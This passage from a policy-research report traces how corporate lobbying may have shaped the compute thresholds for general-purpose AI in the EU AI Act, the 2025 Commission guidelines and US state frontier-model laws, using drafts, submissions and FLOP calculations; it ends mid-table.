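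People should also code a sample without seeing the program's answers, because seeing a label makes it easier to agree with it. For eleven steps of the DOCKET process, a single annotator judged about ten items per step with the language model's label in view, and accepted 97 of the 102 labels that could be decided. (The paper's main text gives 50 items per step, but its appendix gives ten.) That check also did not yet cover the step that links a claim to a provision in the final rule, and the 1,000-case sample depends on that step. Fan and Yao's blind coding was a much more demanding check, and it revealed that their classifier didn't work.

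Missed matches are harder to check than false ones. Fan and Yao gave their language model only pairs whose embeddings had a similarity of at least 0.3, and they didn't measure how many genuine matches this excluded. To estimate that, someone has to read a random sample of the discarded pairs. Researchers studying thresholds in AI rules should also search the discarded text for numbers.

Researchers could test how often a program finds influence where there was none by running it on letters that can't have shaped the definition, such as those that arrived after officials had settled the final text or those from the same companies about an unrelated rule. If the program flags 10% of these letters, a rate of 12% among the real submissions is little evidence of influence. The texts compared should also include sources that both companies and officials may have drawn on, such as earlier laws,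 the OECD's definitions and the officials' own background papers.

For most AI definitions, a researcher can avoid some of these problems by reading the relevant passages herself. A language model can search a few hundred submissions in an afternoon for every mention of a threshold. Two people can then code the requests by hand before they look at the final text.

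## Did firms shape the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models?

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no category for general-purpose AI. By December 2023, negotiators had created one with two tiers of duties, separated by a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Companies fared differently on the category, the duties and the threshold. Most of those on record opposed the category, but negotiators adopted it anyway. Companies got much more of what they wanted on the duties. No company appears to have publicly asked for the 10^25 threshold, and it is unknown who chose it.

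### What business wanted in 2020

The Commission consulted on AI regulation a year before it proposed the law, and Lake's position papers came from the same consultation. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) analysed 505 of the 1,216 responses, leaving out 460 that didn't identify the sender, 119 from outside the EU and 132 from private citizens. Companies and business associations sent 201 of the 505.

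Nobody had to interpret letters for this study, because it used the questionnaire's closed questions. Respondents gave each item a score from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). Six items were worries, such as AI endangering safety or leading to discrimination, and six were possible mandatory requirements, such as human oversight. Tallberg and colleagues averaged each set of six, then estimated the mean for each type of respondent:

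| Respondents | Concern about AI | Support for mandatory requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, such as trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses wanted laxer rules than everyone else, but they still rated mandatory requirements as important. Technology companies rated them 4.06 and other businesses 4.22, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap between businesses and everyone else was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors.

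These ratings are preferences, so they can't show influence. They also concern what the rules should require, not whom they should cover. A company could rate human oversight a 5 and later lobby for a definition that excluded its own products.

### From no category to "foundation models"

The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their "intended purpose". A program for screening job applicants counted as high-risk, but a language model with no particular purpose didn't fit any category. Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU's Political Agreement on the AI Act* points out that the proposal predated the public launch of the first generative AI tools.

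The presidency of the Council passes to a new member state every six months, and several presidencies rewrote the rules for general-purpose AI. *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, traces these versions. Slovenia's text of November 2021 said that the law would not automatically apply to general-purpose AI. France's text of June 2022 reversed this and made providers meet some of the high-risk requirements before release, on the assumption that someone might use their systems for a high-risk purpose.

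That July, Google told the Commission that requirements such as human oversight and data governance would be difficult or even impossible to meet in practice. In November, 23 companies and research institutions, including Microsoft, asked the Czech presidency to delete the separate chapter on general-purpose AI. The US government had also objected.

The Council kept the chapter in the position it adopted in December 2022, which covered general-purpose systems "which may be used in high-risk AI systems", in the words of a later Council note. But it left the Commission to work out the detailed requirements after the law took effect. Wang treats this as a concession to industry, while the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) describes the Czech presidency as going further than its predecessors, because it wanted high-risk general-purpose AI to meet all the high-risk obligations. Both descriptions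 can be right, since the text provided for more duties but postponed them. A researcher who codes each draft only as stricter or weaker would miss either the added duties or the delay.

The French presidency brought general-purpose AI into the Council's text five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. According to the Brussels think tank CERRE (2025), models like ChatGPT led lawmakers to add separate rules for general-purpose models. That plausibly explains what Parliament did after the release, but not the Council's earlier text.

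Lobbying of Parliament peaked in March 2023. Members registered 67 meetings on the Act that month, including seven with the American Chamber of Commerce and four each with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, by Wang's count. OpenAI argued in a white paper that general-purpose AI posed little risk overall and that the company could police risky uses itself. In May its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply, but took it back two days later.

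Parliament made its text stricter anyway, adopting rules for "foundation models" in June 2023. According to Gibson Dunn's *The EU Agrees on a Path Forward for the AI Act* (2023), the definition covered models that were trained on broad data, were "designed for generality of output" and could be put to many uses. Providers of all such models, whatever their size, would have had to test for and reduce risks, control data quality and write extensive documentation. In *EU AI Act* (2023), a list of requests from the same month, the business federation Polish Confederation Lewiatan asked legislators to keep the original proposal's "technology-neutral, risk-based approach" instead.

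Parliament's text required providers to disclose how much computing power they had used, but it set no compute threshold. Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre, later suggested stating that amount in floating-point operations (FLOP). Compute was therefore in the draft law as something to report before it became a way of choosing which models to regulate.

### October to December 2023

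By October the negotiators were discussing tiers, with extra duties for "very capable foundation models" and for general-purpose systems "at scale", meaning those with many users. The large US companies had mostly stopped opposing the category but disagreed with one another about its borders. Wang reports that Microsoft recommended a compute threshold to separate "advanced foundation models" from the rest. Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) called compute, user numbers and training data "unsuitable to determine risk". Google pointed out that better algorithms can reach the same performance with fewer FLOP, and that two models with equal compute can differ greatly in how carefully their developers tested them. If there had to be an extra tier, Google wanted it defined by performance benchmarks, which it compared to crash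 tests for cars.

Some civil society groups also wanted a compute threshold. RCG, a science-policy organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, proposed defining a "frontier model" as a highly capable foundation model whose training compute exceeded a set threshold. A researcher who had only Microsoft's paper could easily attribute the Act's compute threshold to Microsoft.

In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models. Their joint paper, "An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act", proposed codes of conduct and model cards (short documents that describe a model). Two European startups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had been asking for rules on applications instead of models. On 27 November, technology trade associations also complained about "diverging and unclear scopes and definitions" (DOT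 Europe, 2023).

The Commission answered the three governments with a compromise that kept binding rules but introduced a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Two versions from the following weeks are public. The first is in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note dated 28 November. The second is the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), whose file name gives the date as 6 December, the day the final talks began.

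| | 28 November | 6 December |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | "capable to competently perform a wide range of distinctive tasks" | Much the same, but the model must also display "significant generality" |
| Presumed to have high-impact capabilities | "amount of compute" above 10^26 FLOP | "cumulative amount of compute" above 10^25 FLOP |
| Presumed to have significant reach | 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Presumption removed |
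| Model evaluation | All general-purpose models | Only models with systemic risk |
| Adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | Not required | Required for models with systemic risk |
| Open-source models | No exemption yet | Exempt from most duties, unless they pose systemic risk |

In eight days the text changed in both directions. The threshold fell tenfold, which brought more models into the upper tier. The word "cumulative" may have had a similar effect. If a developer trained a model in two stages, using 6 × 10^24 FLOP and then 5 × 10^24, it could have argued without that word that neither stage exceeded a 10^25 threshold. A cumulative count adds the stages together, so the model exceeds the threshold at 1.1 × 10^25.

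Other changes favored the companies. Providers below the threshold no longer had to evaluate their models in the way the November text required, and many open-source developers were exempt from most of the remaining duties. The number of business users no longer triggered a presumption, though Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) reports that it remained one of the criteria for designating a model below the threshold. Whether a study found that companies won or lost that week would therefore depend on whether it tracked only the duties of smaller providers or only the threshold.

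### Mistral and Aleph Alpha

Most of the published argument about who influenced the deal concerns the two startups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) claims that their lobbying "tipped the scales". Mistral, which had only 22 employees, met the head of the Commission department responsible for AI just over two months after it was founded in April 2023. It also attended a dinner with President Macron. Its main lobbyist, Cédric O, had called for more regulation when he was France's secretary of state for digital affairs. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, and its founder attended a retreat of the whole cabinet. Its lobby papers, which LobbyControl obtained, insisted that the law should regulate applications and not models, a position the German government then took.

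Wang reaches a similar conclusion by process tracing. He asks why Parliament's text got stricter even though the large US companies lobbied hard before June 2023, while the negotiators made concessions after the startups became active. He tests whether the startups had exclusive access to their governments, used different arguments or tactics, or seemed more believable. He rejects the second explanation because large and small companies alike warned that strict rules would damage European competitiveness. He accepts the other two, and attributes the startups' credibility to their status as European champions, since he found that they supplied less technical detail than Google or OpenAI.

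The claim passes the obvious hoop tests. Both companies had access to their governments before those governments opposed binding rules in November, and both had asked for something close to what the governments then demanded. Wang, citing LobbyControl, reports that German ministers also discussed Aleph Alpha's arguments one by one, so the arguments did reach them.

The closest thing to direct evidence of influence is a remark by Stanislas Polu, founder of another French startup, Dust. After the dinner with Macron, he wrote that he could "say something one week" and see the state announce something based on it the next. This is good evidence that startups could influence French announcements on AI, but it isn't evidence about the joint paper, because Polu was speaking for himself, not Mistral, and wrote this in June, about five months before the paper.

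Other explanations for the governments' stance are also possible. A memo from the German economy ministry (BMWK), quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory, recommended "making the BMWK visible" in AI as early as April 2023, before the run of meetings with Aleph Alpha. A government looking for a national champion may have sought out the company. Italy also signed the joint paper, and Corporate Europe Observatory names no Italian equivalent of Mistral.

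Wang's before-and-after comparison has a more serious flaw, because the negotiators changed at the same time as the lobbyists. Until June 2023, Parliament was writing its own position. Afterwards it had to agree on a text with the Council, whose position was less demanding. The result was likely to be weaker than Parliament's text even without Mistral's lobbying. Anyone who wanted a law also had a reason to make concessions, because Spain's Council presidency ended in December and European elections were due the following June.

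The startups may not have been the only companies with access to national governments. Wang found few records of large US companies lobbying those governments on the Act, but Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the chief executives of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft travelled to Europe to meet heads of state. It also cites the journalist Luca Bertuzzi's report that many people involved in the Act noticed the large companies lobbying less towards the end, because Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them. If that is right, the companies acted as a coalition, and there is little point in dividing the credit by company size. Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral in February 2024, and Green members of Parliament asked the Commission whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft's lobbying. The investment was announced after the deal on the Act, so it doesn't show that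 the two companies coordinated before the deal.

The startups probably strengthened French and German opposition to binding rules. How much they changed the Act is harder to establish, because the two governments didn't get what they demanded.

### The category and its duties

The Act has a chapter imposing binding duties on general-purpose AI, although Microsoft and its co-signatories wanted no such chapter and the three governments wanted only codes of conduct. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, wrote during the final talks that Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed", and this outcome supports that view. Lobbying may still have prevented broader rules, such as the French presidency's idea of applying high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI by default.

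The case that companies changed the law is strongest for the duties it places on general-purpose models. Compared with Parliament's text of June 2023, the final deal dropped or weakened fundamental rights checks and external audits, and reserved the heavier duties for models with systemic risk. Arthur Mensch of Mistral called the result "perfectly manageable for us", and Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, praised "significant improvements on the finish line". Both men were describing an outcome they liked, which is preference attainment. But the same deal was a defeat for companies when compared with the 2021 proposal, which had no duties for these models.

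It's also hard to match the changes to particular companies. Google asked for benchmarks, and the Act allows officials to classify a model by its measured capabilities, with compute as a proxy. But negotiators were already discussing "very capable" models when Google wrote its paper, so Google may have been encouraging them to do what they already intended. Google also objected to mandatory testing by outsiders. The December text requires adversarial testing but doesn't require outsiders to do it.

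The argument that strict duties would ruin European startups could be challenged with evidence on compliance costs. On 9 December 2023, the day negotiators reached the deal, law professor Hacker (2023) cited a new study that put the cost of compliance at about 1% of total development costs, even for models trained with 10^24 FLOP. The study dated from the same month, so the negotiators had little chance to use it.

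Business gained more clearly from an exemption to the Act's high-risk category than from anything in the definition of general-purpose models. Under Article 6(3), a system used in a sensitive area such as hiring can escape the category if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task or improves the result of work a person has already finished. Gibson Dunn explains that providers judge for themselves whether they qualify, although authorities can check and fine them. Whole products can therefore avoid the Act's heaviest rules on the provider's own assessment. Lewiatan had asked legislators to "narrow down the definition of high-risk AI", and the exemption does so, but the request was so general that almost any exemption would have matched it. Gibson Dunn also cites a news report that leading members of Parliament pressed on with the revision despite a negative legal opinion, which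 could reflect lobbying or their own conviction that the category was too broad.

### Where 10^25 came from

The earlier figure, 10^26, probably came from President Biden's executive order on AI, which used it for a reporting requirement on 30 October 2023, three weeks before it appeared in the Commission's compromise. No published document confirms the link.

The official reason for the change to 10^25 is thin. *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*, a report on a Commission press conference after the deal, says the aim was to capture the then-current generation of frontier models. The Commission also told reporters that the negotiators had not discussed whether the threshold would cover GPT-4 or Google's Gemini. A later Commission question-and-answer page likewise says the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models.

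This explanation fits the direction of the change. If GPT-4 was the only model above 10^25 at the time, as Corporate Europe Observatory thought, a threshold of 10^26 would probably have covered no model on the market. But OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training compute, so officials must have relied on outside estimates or on what developers told them. Nobody has published which they used.

The change also counts against the idea that companies dictated the number. A company that wanted 10^26 would score 0 − 1 = −1 for the move from the November draft to the December one. Wang nevertheless presents the cut to 10^25 as a deepening of the compromise with industry. He is right that both figures spared most models, and that any threshold was a retreat from Parliament's plan to cover all foundation models equally. But a lower threshold catches more models, so this step went the other way. (He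 also describes the figure as operations per second, which would make it a measure of a computer's speed instead of the total work done in training.)

In March 2024, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, worked out what the two figures meant in money. Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, assumed a chip capable of 2 × 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% efficiency and costing $2 an hour:

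10^25 / (2 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 3.5 million chip-hours ≈ $7 million

Adding 50% for failed runs and other problems brought the estimated training cost to about $10 million at the EU threshold and $104 million at the American one. Very few companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, but many had spent more than $10 million. Clark predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies than it expected. He was right about the direction. Epoch AI had counted 33 models by mid-2025, and the pressure to raise the threshold came later.

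Clark guessed that Mistral's newest model, Mistral Large, was one of those already above the threshold. If so, the company that supposedly swayed the rules had accepted a threshold that covered its own best model within about three months, when the previous draft would not have. Mistral may have misjudged how fast it would grow, cared more about the duties than the threshold, or had no say in the threshold at all.

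Clark's post doesn't discuss how the EU arrived at 10^25, and neither published draft gives a reason for the figure. The Commission's Joint Research Centre had advised on the Act since 2020, but it began studying the technical questions internally, including compute, only after the December deal, according to the editors' note in the study by Erben and colleagues. It is not publicly known who proposed the tenfold cut, which estimates they used, or whether any company commented on it in the eight days between the two drafts.

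Some of the missing evidence probably exists. The December text shows changes from an earlier "Commission compromise proposal v2", and its file name is labelled version 4. The intermediate versions and the emails sent with them could show when the 10^25 threshold first appeared and who added it.

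## Did submissions change the EU's 2025 guidelines and its compute thresholds?

Any effect of submissions is much easier to trace in the EU's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models than in the negotiations of 2023, because the draft threshold, several submissions and the final threshold are all public. In April 2025 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for these models, proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP for deciding which models count as general-purpose. It accepted responses for a month. The Commission set the threshold at 10^23 FLOP in the guidelines it issued on 18 July.

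None of the companies and associations discussed below asked for the new 10^23 threshold. They got several other changes they wanted, at least in part, and one of these relaxed the rules far more than the new threshold did.

### Changes between April and July

The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) and the European Commission's final text differ on ten points that affect who has duties:

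| Point | April draft | July guidelines | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10^22 FLOP | Above 10^23 FLOP | Fewer models covered |
| Status of the figure | A presumption that providers can rebut | An "indicative criterion" | Small |
| Output | Text or images | Language, including speech, or images or video made from text | More speech and video models covered |
| Changes by the original provider | Create a new model above a third of the threshold | Never create a new model | Fewer models to document separately |
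| Changes by another company | Make it a provider above a third of the threshold | Make it a provider above a third of the original model's compute | Far fewer companies covered |
| Changes that take a model past 10^25 FLOP | Give the company that makes them the systemic-risk duties | No such rule | Fewer companies covered |
| Synthetic (artificial) training data | Count the compute spent on generating them | Count it unless the data are public | Lower totals for some models |
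| Accuracy | Approximations may change the result by up to 5% | Estimates may be off by up to 30% | More leeway near a threshold |
| Open-source exemption | Paid support ends it | Optional paid support is fine | More models exempt |
| Models that reach the EU inside another company's product | The developer is the provider | The other company is, if the developer had clearly ruled out use in the EU | Duties shift |

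The figure in the first row is the Commission's reading of a vague phrase. A recital in the AI Act, one of the explanatory passages before the articles, treats models as general enough if they have at least a billion parameters and their developers trained them on "a large amount of data". By the usual formula, a model with exactly one billion parameters reaches 10^22 FLOP after

10^22 / (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 trillion tokens.

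A model with one billion parameters needs about 17 trillion tokens of training data to reach 10^23 FLOP. In three months, the Commission had in effect raised the amount of data it counted as large by a factor of ten.

Replacing the presumption with an indicative criterion probably mattered less. In both versions, a model's actual generality can override the compute threshold in either direction. The draft gave a model trained only on code as an example of one that might not count as general-purpose. The final text omits that example and counts code as text, so it may be less favorable to developers of coding models.

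The rule on modified models changed most. Companies often fine-tune someone else's model, meaning that they train it further on their own data. Under the draft, a company that used more than a third of 10^22 FLOP for this, about 3.3 × 10^21, became a provider with duties of its own. The final rule compares the modification with the original model's compute instead. For the earlier example of a model trained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the line is now

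6.3 × 10^24 / 3 = 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP,

or 630 times higher than in the draft. A bank that fine-tuned this model with 10^22 FLOP would have been a provider under the April text but isn't one under the July text. A law firm's comparison of the two documents, Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), describes this threshold as unchanged, which shows how easy it is to miss a change when the words "a third" stay the same.

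The Commission justified the new rule on the grounds that training a larger model on the same amount of data takes more compute, so a fixed threshold would be harsher on companies that modify large models. The change may affect few companies for now, since officials wrote in both versions that few modifications were likely to reach the threshold.

Compute spent generating synthetic data counts towards the threshold only if the developer keeps the data private. In the earlier example, where this compute took the model just over 10^25 FLOP, the model is presumed to pose systemic risk if the data are private but not if they are publicly accessible. The Commission argues that public synthetic data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. The final text is stricter about private data than the draft was. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must now count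 the compute for all 100.

The 30% error margin can also determine whether a model is counted as above the 10^25 FLOP threshold. A provider could report 8 × 10^24 FLOP when it actually used 1.04 × 10^25, and its estimate would still be acceptable under the guidelines.

### Requests and outcomes

The Association for Financial Markets in Europe answered the AI Office's questions on behalf of banks and other financial firms (AFME, *Consultation Response*, 2025). The Business Software Alliance objected to the whole approach and called the compute test "an arbitrary threshold" in a statement (BSA, 2025).

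A third set of requests comes from an unsigned paper in Germany's public register of lobbyists, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*. Microsoft's German subsidiary sent it to the German economy ministry on 23 June 2025, according to Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2026). The consultation had closed a month earlier, but the Commission showed EU governments a version of the guidelines on 30 June, a week after Microsoft sent the paper. Part of the paper repeats a question from the consultation form and answers it, so Microsoft may well have sent the AI Office something similar in May.

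Academics also made two sets of requests. Erben and colleagues wrote their study of compute thresholds as members of a pool of experts advising the Commission. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts wanted the Commission to revise the 10^25 threshold and add a way for providers to rebut it.

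The table compares requests about scope with the July guidelines or, for the 10^25 threshold, with the law in December 2026.

| Who | Request | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFME | Keep 10^22 for now | Raised to 10^23 | Not met |
| AFME | Use other criteria besides compute, such as range of tasks | Compute is still the main test, but narrow models can fall outside, as in the draft | Partly met |
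| AFME | Don't make companies providers for ordinary fine-tuning | Much higher line, still measured in compute | Partly met |
| AFME | Exclude models shared within a corporate group | No such exclusion | Not met |
| AFME | Deny the open-source exemption to restrictive licences, as in another EU law | Several restrictions disqualify a licence, but no link to that law | Partly met |
| BSA | Replace the compute test with one based on capabilities | Compute test kept | Not met |
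| BSA | Cover modifiers only if they significantly increase capabilities and risks | Similar principle, but with a compute test | Partly met |
| Microsoft | Keep compute as the indicator for now | Kept, as in the draft | Met |
| Microsoft | Allow a capability test as an optional alternative | Commission may consider benchmarks in future | Not met |
| Microsoft | Leave out compute spent on synthetic data | Left out only for public data | Partly met |
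| Microsoft | Stop adding a modifier's compute to the original model's | Explicit rule gone, but large modifications may still count | Partly met |
| Microsoft | Accept robust estimates of compute | Any method within 30% | Met |
| Microsoft | Let open-source models keep the exemption when a licence permits paid services | Optional services allowed, but not paid access as the only way to use the model | Partly met |
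| Microsoft | Accept standard open-source licences but not restrictive ones such as Llama 4's | Restrictions listed, no licences named | Partly met |
| Microsoft | Raise 10^25 to 10^26 | Still 10^25 | Not met |
| Erben and colleagues | Count all compute that directly updates a model's parameters, with specific exclusions | Adopted | Met |
| Erben and colleagues | Aim the systemic-risk threshold at the top 10 to 20 models | Still 10^25 | Not met |
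| Bengio and other experts | Revise 10^25 and add a way to rebut it | Still 10^25, but the Act already lets providers contest it | Partly met |

Business made 15 of these requests. Officials met two in full, met eight in part and rejected five. The success rate is 13% if only full successes count and 67% if partial ones are included. Neither figure is strong evidence about business in general, because three submissions are a tiny sample and some of the codes are debatable. For example, a second coder might mark Microsoft's request for a capability test as partly met, because a provider above the 10^25 threshold can submit benchmark results to argue that its model is less capable than the presumption implies.

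One of Microsoft's two full successes was a request for something already in the draft, so the company may only have defended it. The other request, on estimates, matches the final text more closely. Microsoft wanted companies to be allowed to use robust estimation methods if they could explain their calculations, and the final guidelines let providers choose a method if they document their assumptions.

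The change to the rule on adding up compute matches Microsoft's paper most closely. Under the draft, a company that modified a model could take on systemic-risk duties if the original training and the modification together exceeded 10^25 FLOP. Microsoft objected that a small company could cross that threshold with a minor change to a model just below it. Suppose the original model took 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and the company added 2 × 10^23. The draft would have given the company those duties, but under the final text it isn't a provider at all, because it used far less than a third of the original compute. If it had added 4 × 10^24, it would be a provider and would probably have to count the original compute too, since the guidelines still include the training behind any existing parameters that a developer starts from. The final text therefore removed the case Microsoft had complained about, but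 other respondents may have made the same objection, and the AI Office could have noticed the problem itself.

All three business submissions asked for looser rules on modified models, but none proposed setting the threshold at a third of the original model's compute. The Commission may have accepted their complaint and devised its own solution. BSA wanted modifiers covered only if they "significantly increase" a model's core capabilities and risks, and the final guidelines refer to a "significant change" in generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The AI Office's draft had already used "significant change" in a similar way, so the similar wording does not show that the Commission borrowed from BSA.

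AFME and Microsoft both pointed out that a company modifying a model may not know how much compute the original took. AFME complained that developers often don't disclose the figure, so banks can't work out their own position. Microsoft called the information potentially "highly sensitive" and noted that the third draft of the Code of Practice expected developers to disclose it only to the authorities. Under the final text, a bank or other company that doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it must use a fixed threshold, normally 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. For the example model above, that is about one-sixtieth of the threshold for a company that knows the real figure.

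Microsoft asked for a rule on open-source licences that would have kept Meta's Llama 4 out of the exemption and so increased a competitor's duties. AFME made a similar request, perhaps because its members want more information from the developers whose models they use. That might also explain why AFME was content with a threshold of 10^22, since its members use more models than they train and a low threshold gives more of their suppliers documentation duties.

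### Where 10^23 came from

The Commission explains the new figure in a footnote. The AI Office had looked at four models to estimate how much compute developers typically use for a model of about a billion parameters. The Commission writes that the models below 10^23 came from academic groups and other non-commercial developers, who trained them only for research. It judged these models unrepresentative of those the Act should cover.

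The calculations in the two annexes make it possible to check this explanation:

| | Models | Range (FLOP) | Average on a scale of powers of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| April draft | 4 | 3 × 10^21 to 1.2 × 10^23 | 2.7 × 10^22 |
| April draft without the two smallest totals | 2 | 7.5 × 10^22 to 1.2 × 10^23 | 9.5 × 10^22 |
| July guidelines | 8 | 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 | 1.8 × 10^23 |

The Commission dropped the two models with the smallest compute totals and added six new ones, all above 10^23. Dropping the two alone would have brought the average close to 10^23. The official explanation can therefore account for the size of the change without assuming that lobbying had any effect.

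It isn't quite accurate, though. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP appears in both lists, so either it wasn't a research model or the Commission kept one it considered unrepresentative. The Commission also doesn't explain how it chose the six additions. The list could look the same if officials had settled on 10^23 first and looked for examples afterwards.

The footnote does not identify who first objected to covering the research models. A university might have done so to protect its own projects, or a company might have wanted to keep a small commercial model outside the rules. The Commission asked in its consultation form whether 10^22 was reasonable and invited respondents to suggest another figure, so it holds numerical answers that could help settle this. If many respondents proposed 10^23 and pointed to the research models, the consultation probably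 mattered. If hardly anyone did, the objection more likely came from the experts or the AI Office's own staff.

The Commission might also have changed the 10^22 threshold even if nobody had objected. The AI Office called its April text a working document that didn't prejudge the final decision, and warned that the threshold in particular was likely to change as technology developed. The draft regulations Logeart studied had already passed internal approval, so she could assume they would have stayed the same without objections. The version that governments saw on 30 June would narrow down the date of each change. If it still had the old rule on adding up compute, for instance, officials removed the rule in the last 18 days.

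### The outside experts

The Commission took advice from outside experts as well as companies. Its Joint Research Centre set up a pool of 15 experts, who worked closely with the AI Office from September 2024 to June 2025. They produced six studies, including one on when a modified model should count as a new one. They also commented on the guidelines during the consultation, according to the editors of the study by Erben and colleagues. In the guidelines, the Commission acknowledges input from the pool, the public consultation and other experts.

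The counting rule in the July guidelines may draw on Erben and colleagues, who recommend counting all computation "directly contributing to parameter updates", with specific exclusions. The guidelines contain the same phrase and a list of exclusions, such as compute used for safety tests or failed experiments. The April draft has neither the phrase nor most of the exclusions. A text-reuse program that searched only company letters would have missed this match.

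However, the experts may have taken the phrase from the guidelines. The study's editors describe the guidelines as "recently published", so the study came out after them, and the editors thank the AI Office for its inputs. The experts might have proposed the phrase in the spring, or officials might have shown them a later draft that contained it. Dated drafts of the study would show which happened. For now, the evidence of influence on this rule is stronger for the experts than for any of the three business groups, because the experts' advice matches the rule in both substance and wording.

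There is less reason to credit them with the 10^23 figure, because Erben and colleagues concentrate on the systemic-risk threshold and a different study in the collection covers which models count as general-purpose. The pool may also have had influence before the public draft. By April 2025 it had been working for seven months, so the text that companies responded to could already have included some of its advice.

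### The campaign to raise 10^25

The guidelines couldn't change the systemic-risk threshold, so raising it required a delegated act. Microsoft argued that the 10^25 threshold included models less capable than those legislators had intended to cover, and asked the Commission to raise it to 10^26, ideally before the duties began to apply on 2 August 2025.

Bertuzzi reported that by the end of July, France and Germany were also pushing for a higher threshold, to ease the burden on local companies. Microsoft had sent its request to the German economy ministry five weeks earlier, so its paper could have contributed to Germany's position. But the German government had its own reasons for wanting lighter rules and had already opposed binding ones in 2023. Linking the paper to Germany's position would require evidence that the ministry used Microsoft's argument or changed its position after receiving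 the paper.

Companies and governments that wanted a higher threshold had support from scientists with no obvious commercial reason to want one. Technical progress makes 10^25 less and less useful for identifying the most advanced models. In mid-2025 the threshold already covered more than the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues considered a suitable target. Their advice supported an increase at that time, but not necessarily to 10^26, which might have covered fewer than ten models.

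Companies, two large member states and independent experts all asked for a change in the same direction, but the Commission did not act quickly. It planned to brief governments on 18 September 2025 and wanted to keep the question separate from its wider simplification of digital rules. An internal note from early February 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and gave lower priority to work on the other criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 in the coming months.

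The threshold was still 10^25 when the Commission's power to fine providers began in August 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office presented an overview of technical developments to the Act's advisory forum on 16 November. The threshold had not changed by December, almost 18 months after Microsoft asked for 10^26.

The delay is evidence that large companies cannot get the definitions they want just by asking. It is less clear that officials rejected the argument, since they may have been short of time, worried about changing the rules just as enforcement began, or unable to agree on a replacement.

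The Commission can also relieve individual companies of duties without changing the threshold. Under Article 52(2), a provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can argue that it doesn't pose systemic risk. In July 2025, the Commission explained how it would judge such claims. A provider can use evidence such as benchmark results to show that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. The Commission will also consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, but it won't accept the argument that safety measures have removed the risk. The duties continue to apply while the Commission decides.

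The Commission compares a model with the most advanced models at the time, so a model at 2 × 10^25 FLOP becomes easier to exempt as newer models improve. If the Commission regularly accepted claims for exemption, the number of models with systemic-risk duties could fall even though the legal threshold stayed at 10^25. A study of industry influence would have to examine these decisions as well as any delegated act.

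Many others besides Microsoft wanted a higher threshold, so if the Commission does raise it, the design of the act might be better evidence of whether Microsoft influenced the decision than the new figure. Regular adjustments to keep 10 to 20 models above the threshold would resemble the experts' advice more than Microsoft's paper, while a single increase to 10^26 would be closer to Microsoft's request.

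## Did firms shape the frontier-model definitions in US state laws?

In September 2025 California's legislature narrowed its definition of a frontier developer, partly to satisfy the bill's opponents, and legislative staff said so in writing. All the registered opponents were business groups. This is better evidence of company influence than researchers have for the EU's thresholds. The companies wanted different things, so it is harder to say which of them succeeded.

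The compute threshold stayed at 10^26 operations, the figure in President Biden's 2023 executive order, from the first California bill in February 2024 through all three state laws. Legislators changed the other tests, which measured performance, cost or revenue, and whether those tests applied in addition to the compute threshold or as alternatives to it.

### What each version covered

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, became law in 2025. New York enacted the RAISE Act in December 2025 and rewrote it within months. Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026.

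These five fictional models show who each version leaves out. The costs are based on Jack Clark's 2024 assumptions, under which 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, not counting failed runs.

| Model | Developer's annual revenue | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2 billion | 2 × 10^26 | $140 million |
| B | $2 billion (same company as A) | 10^25; a modest model trained on A's output | $7 million |
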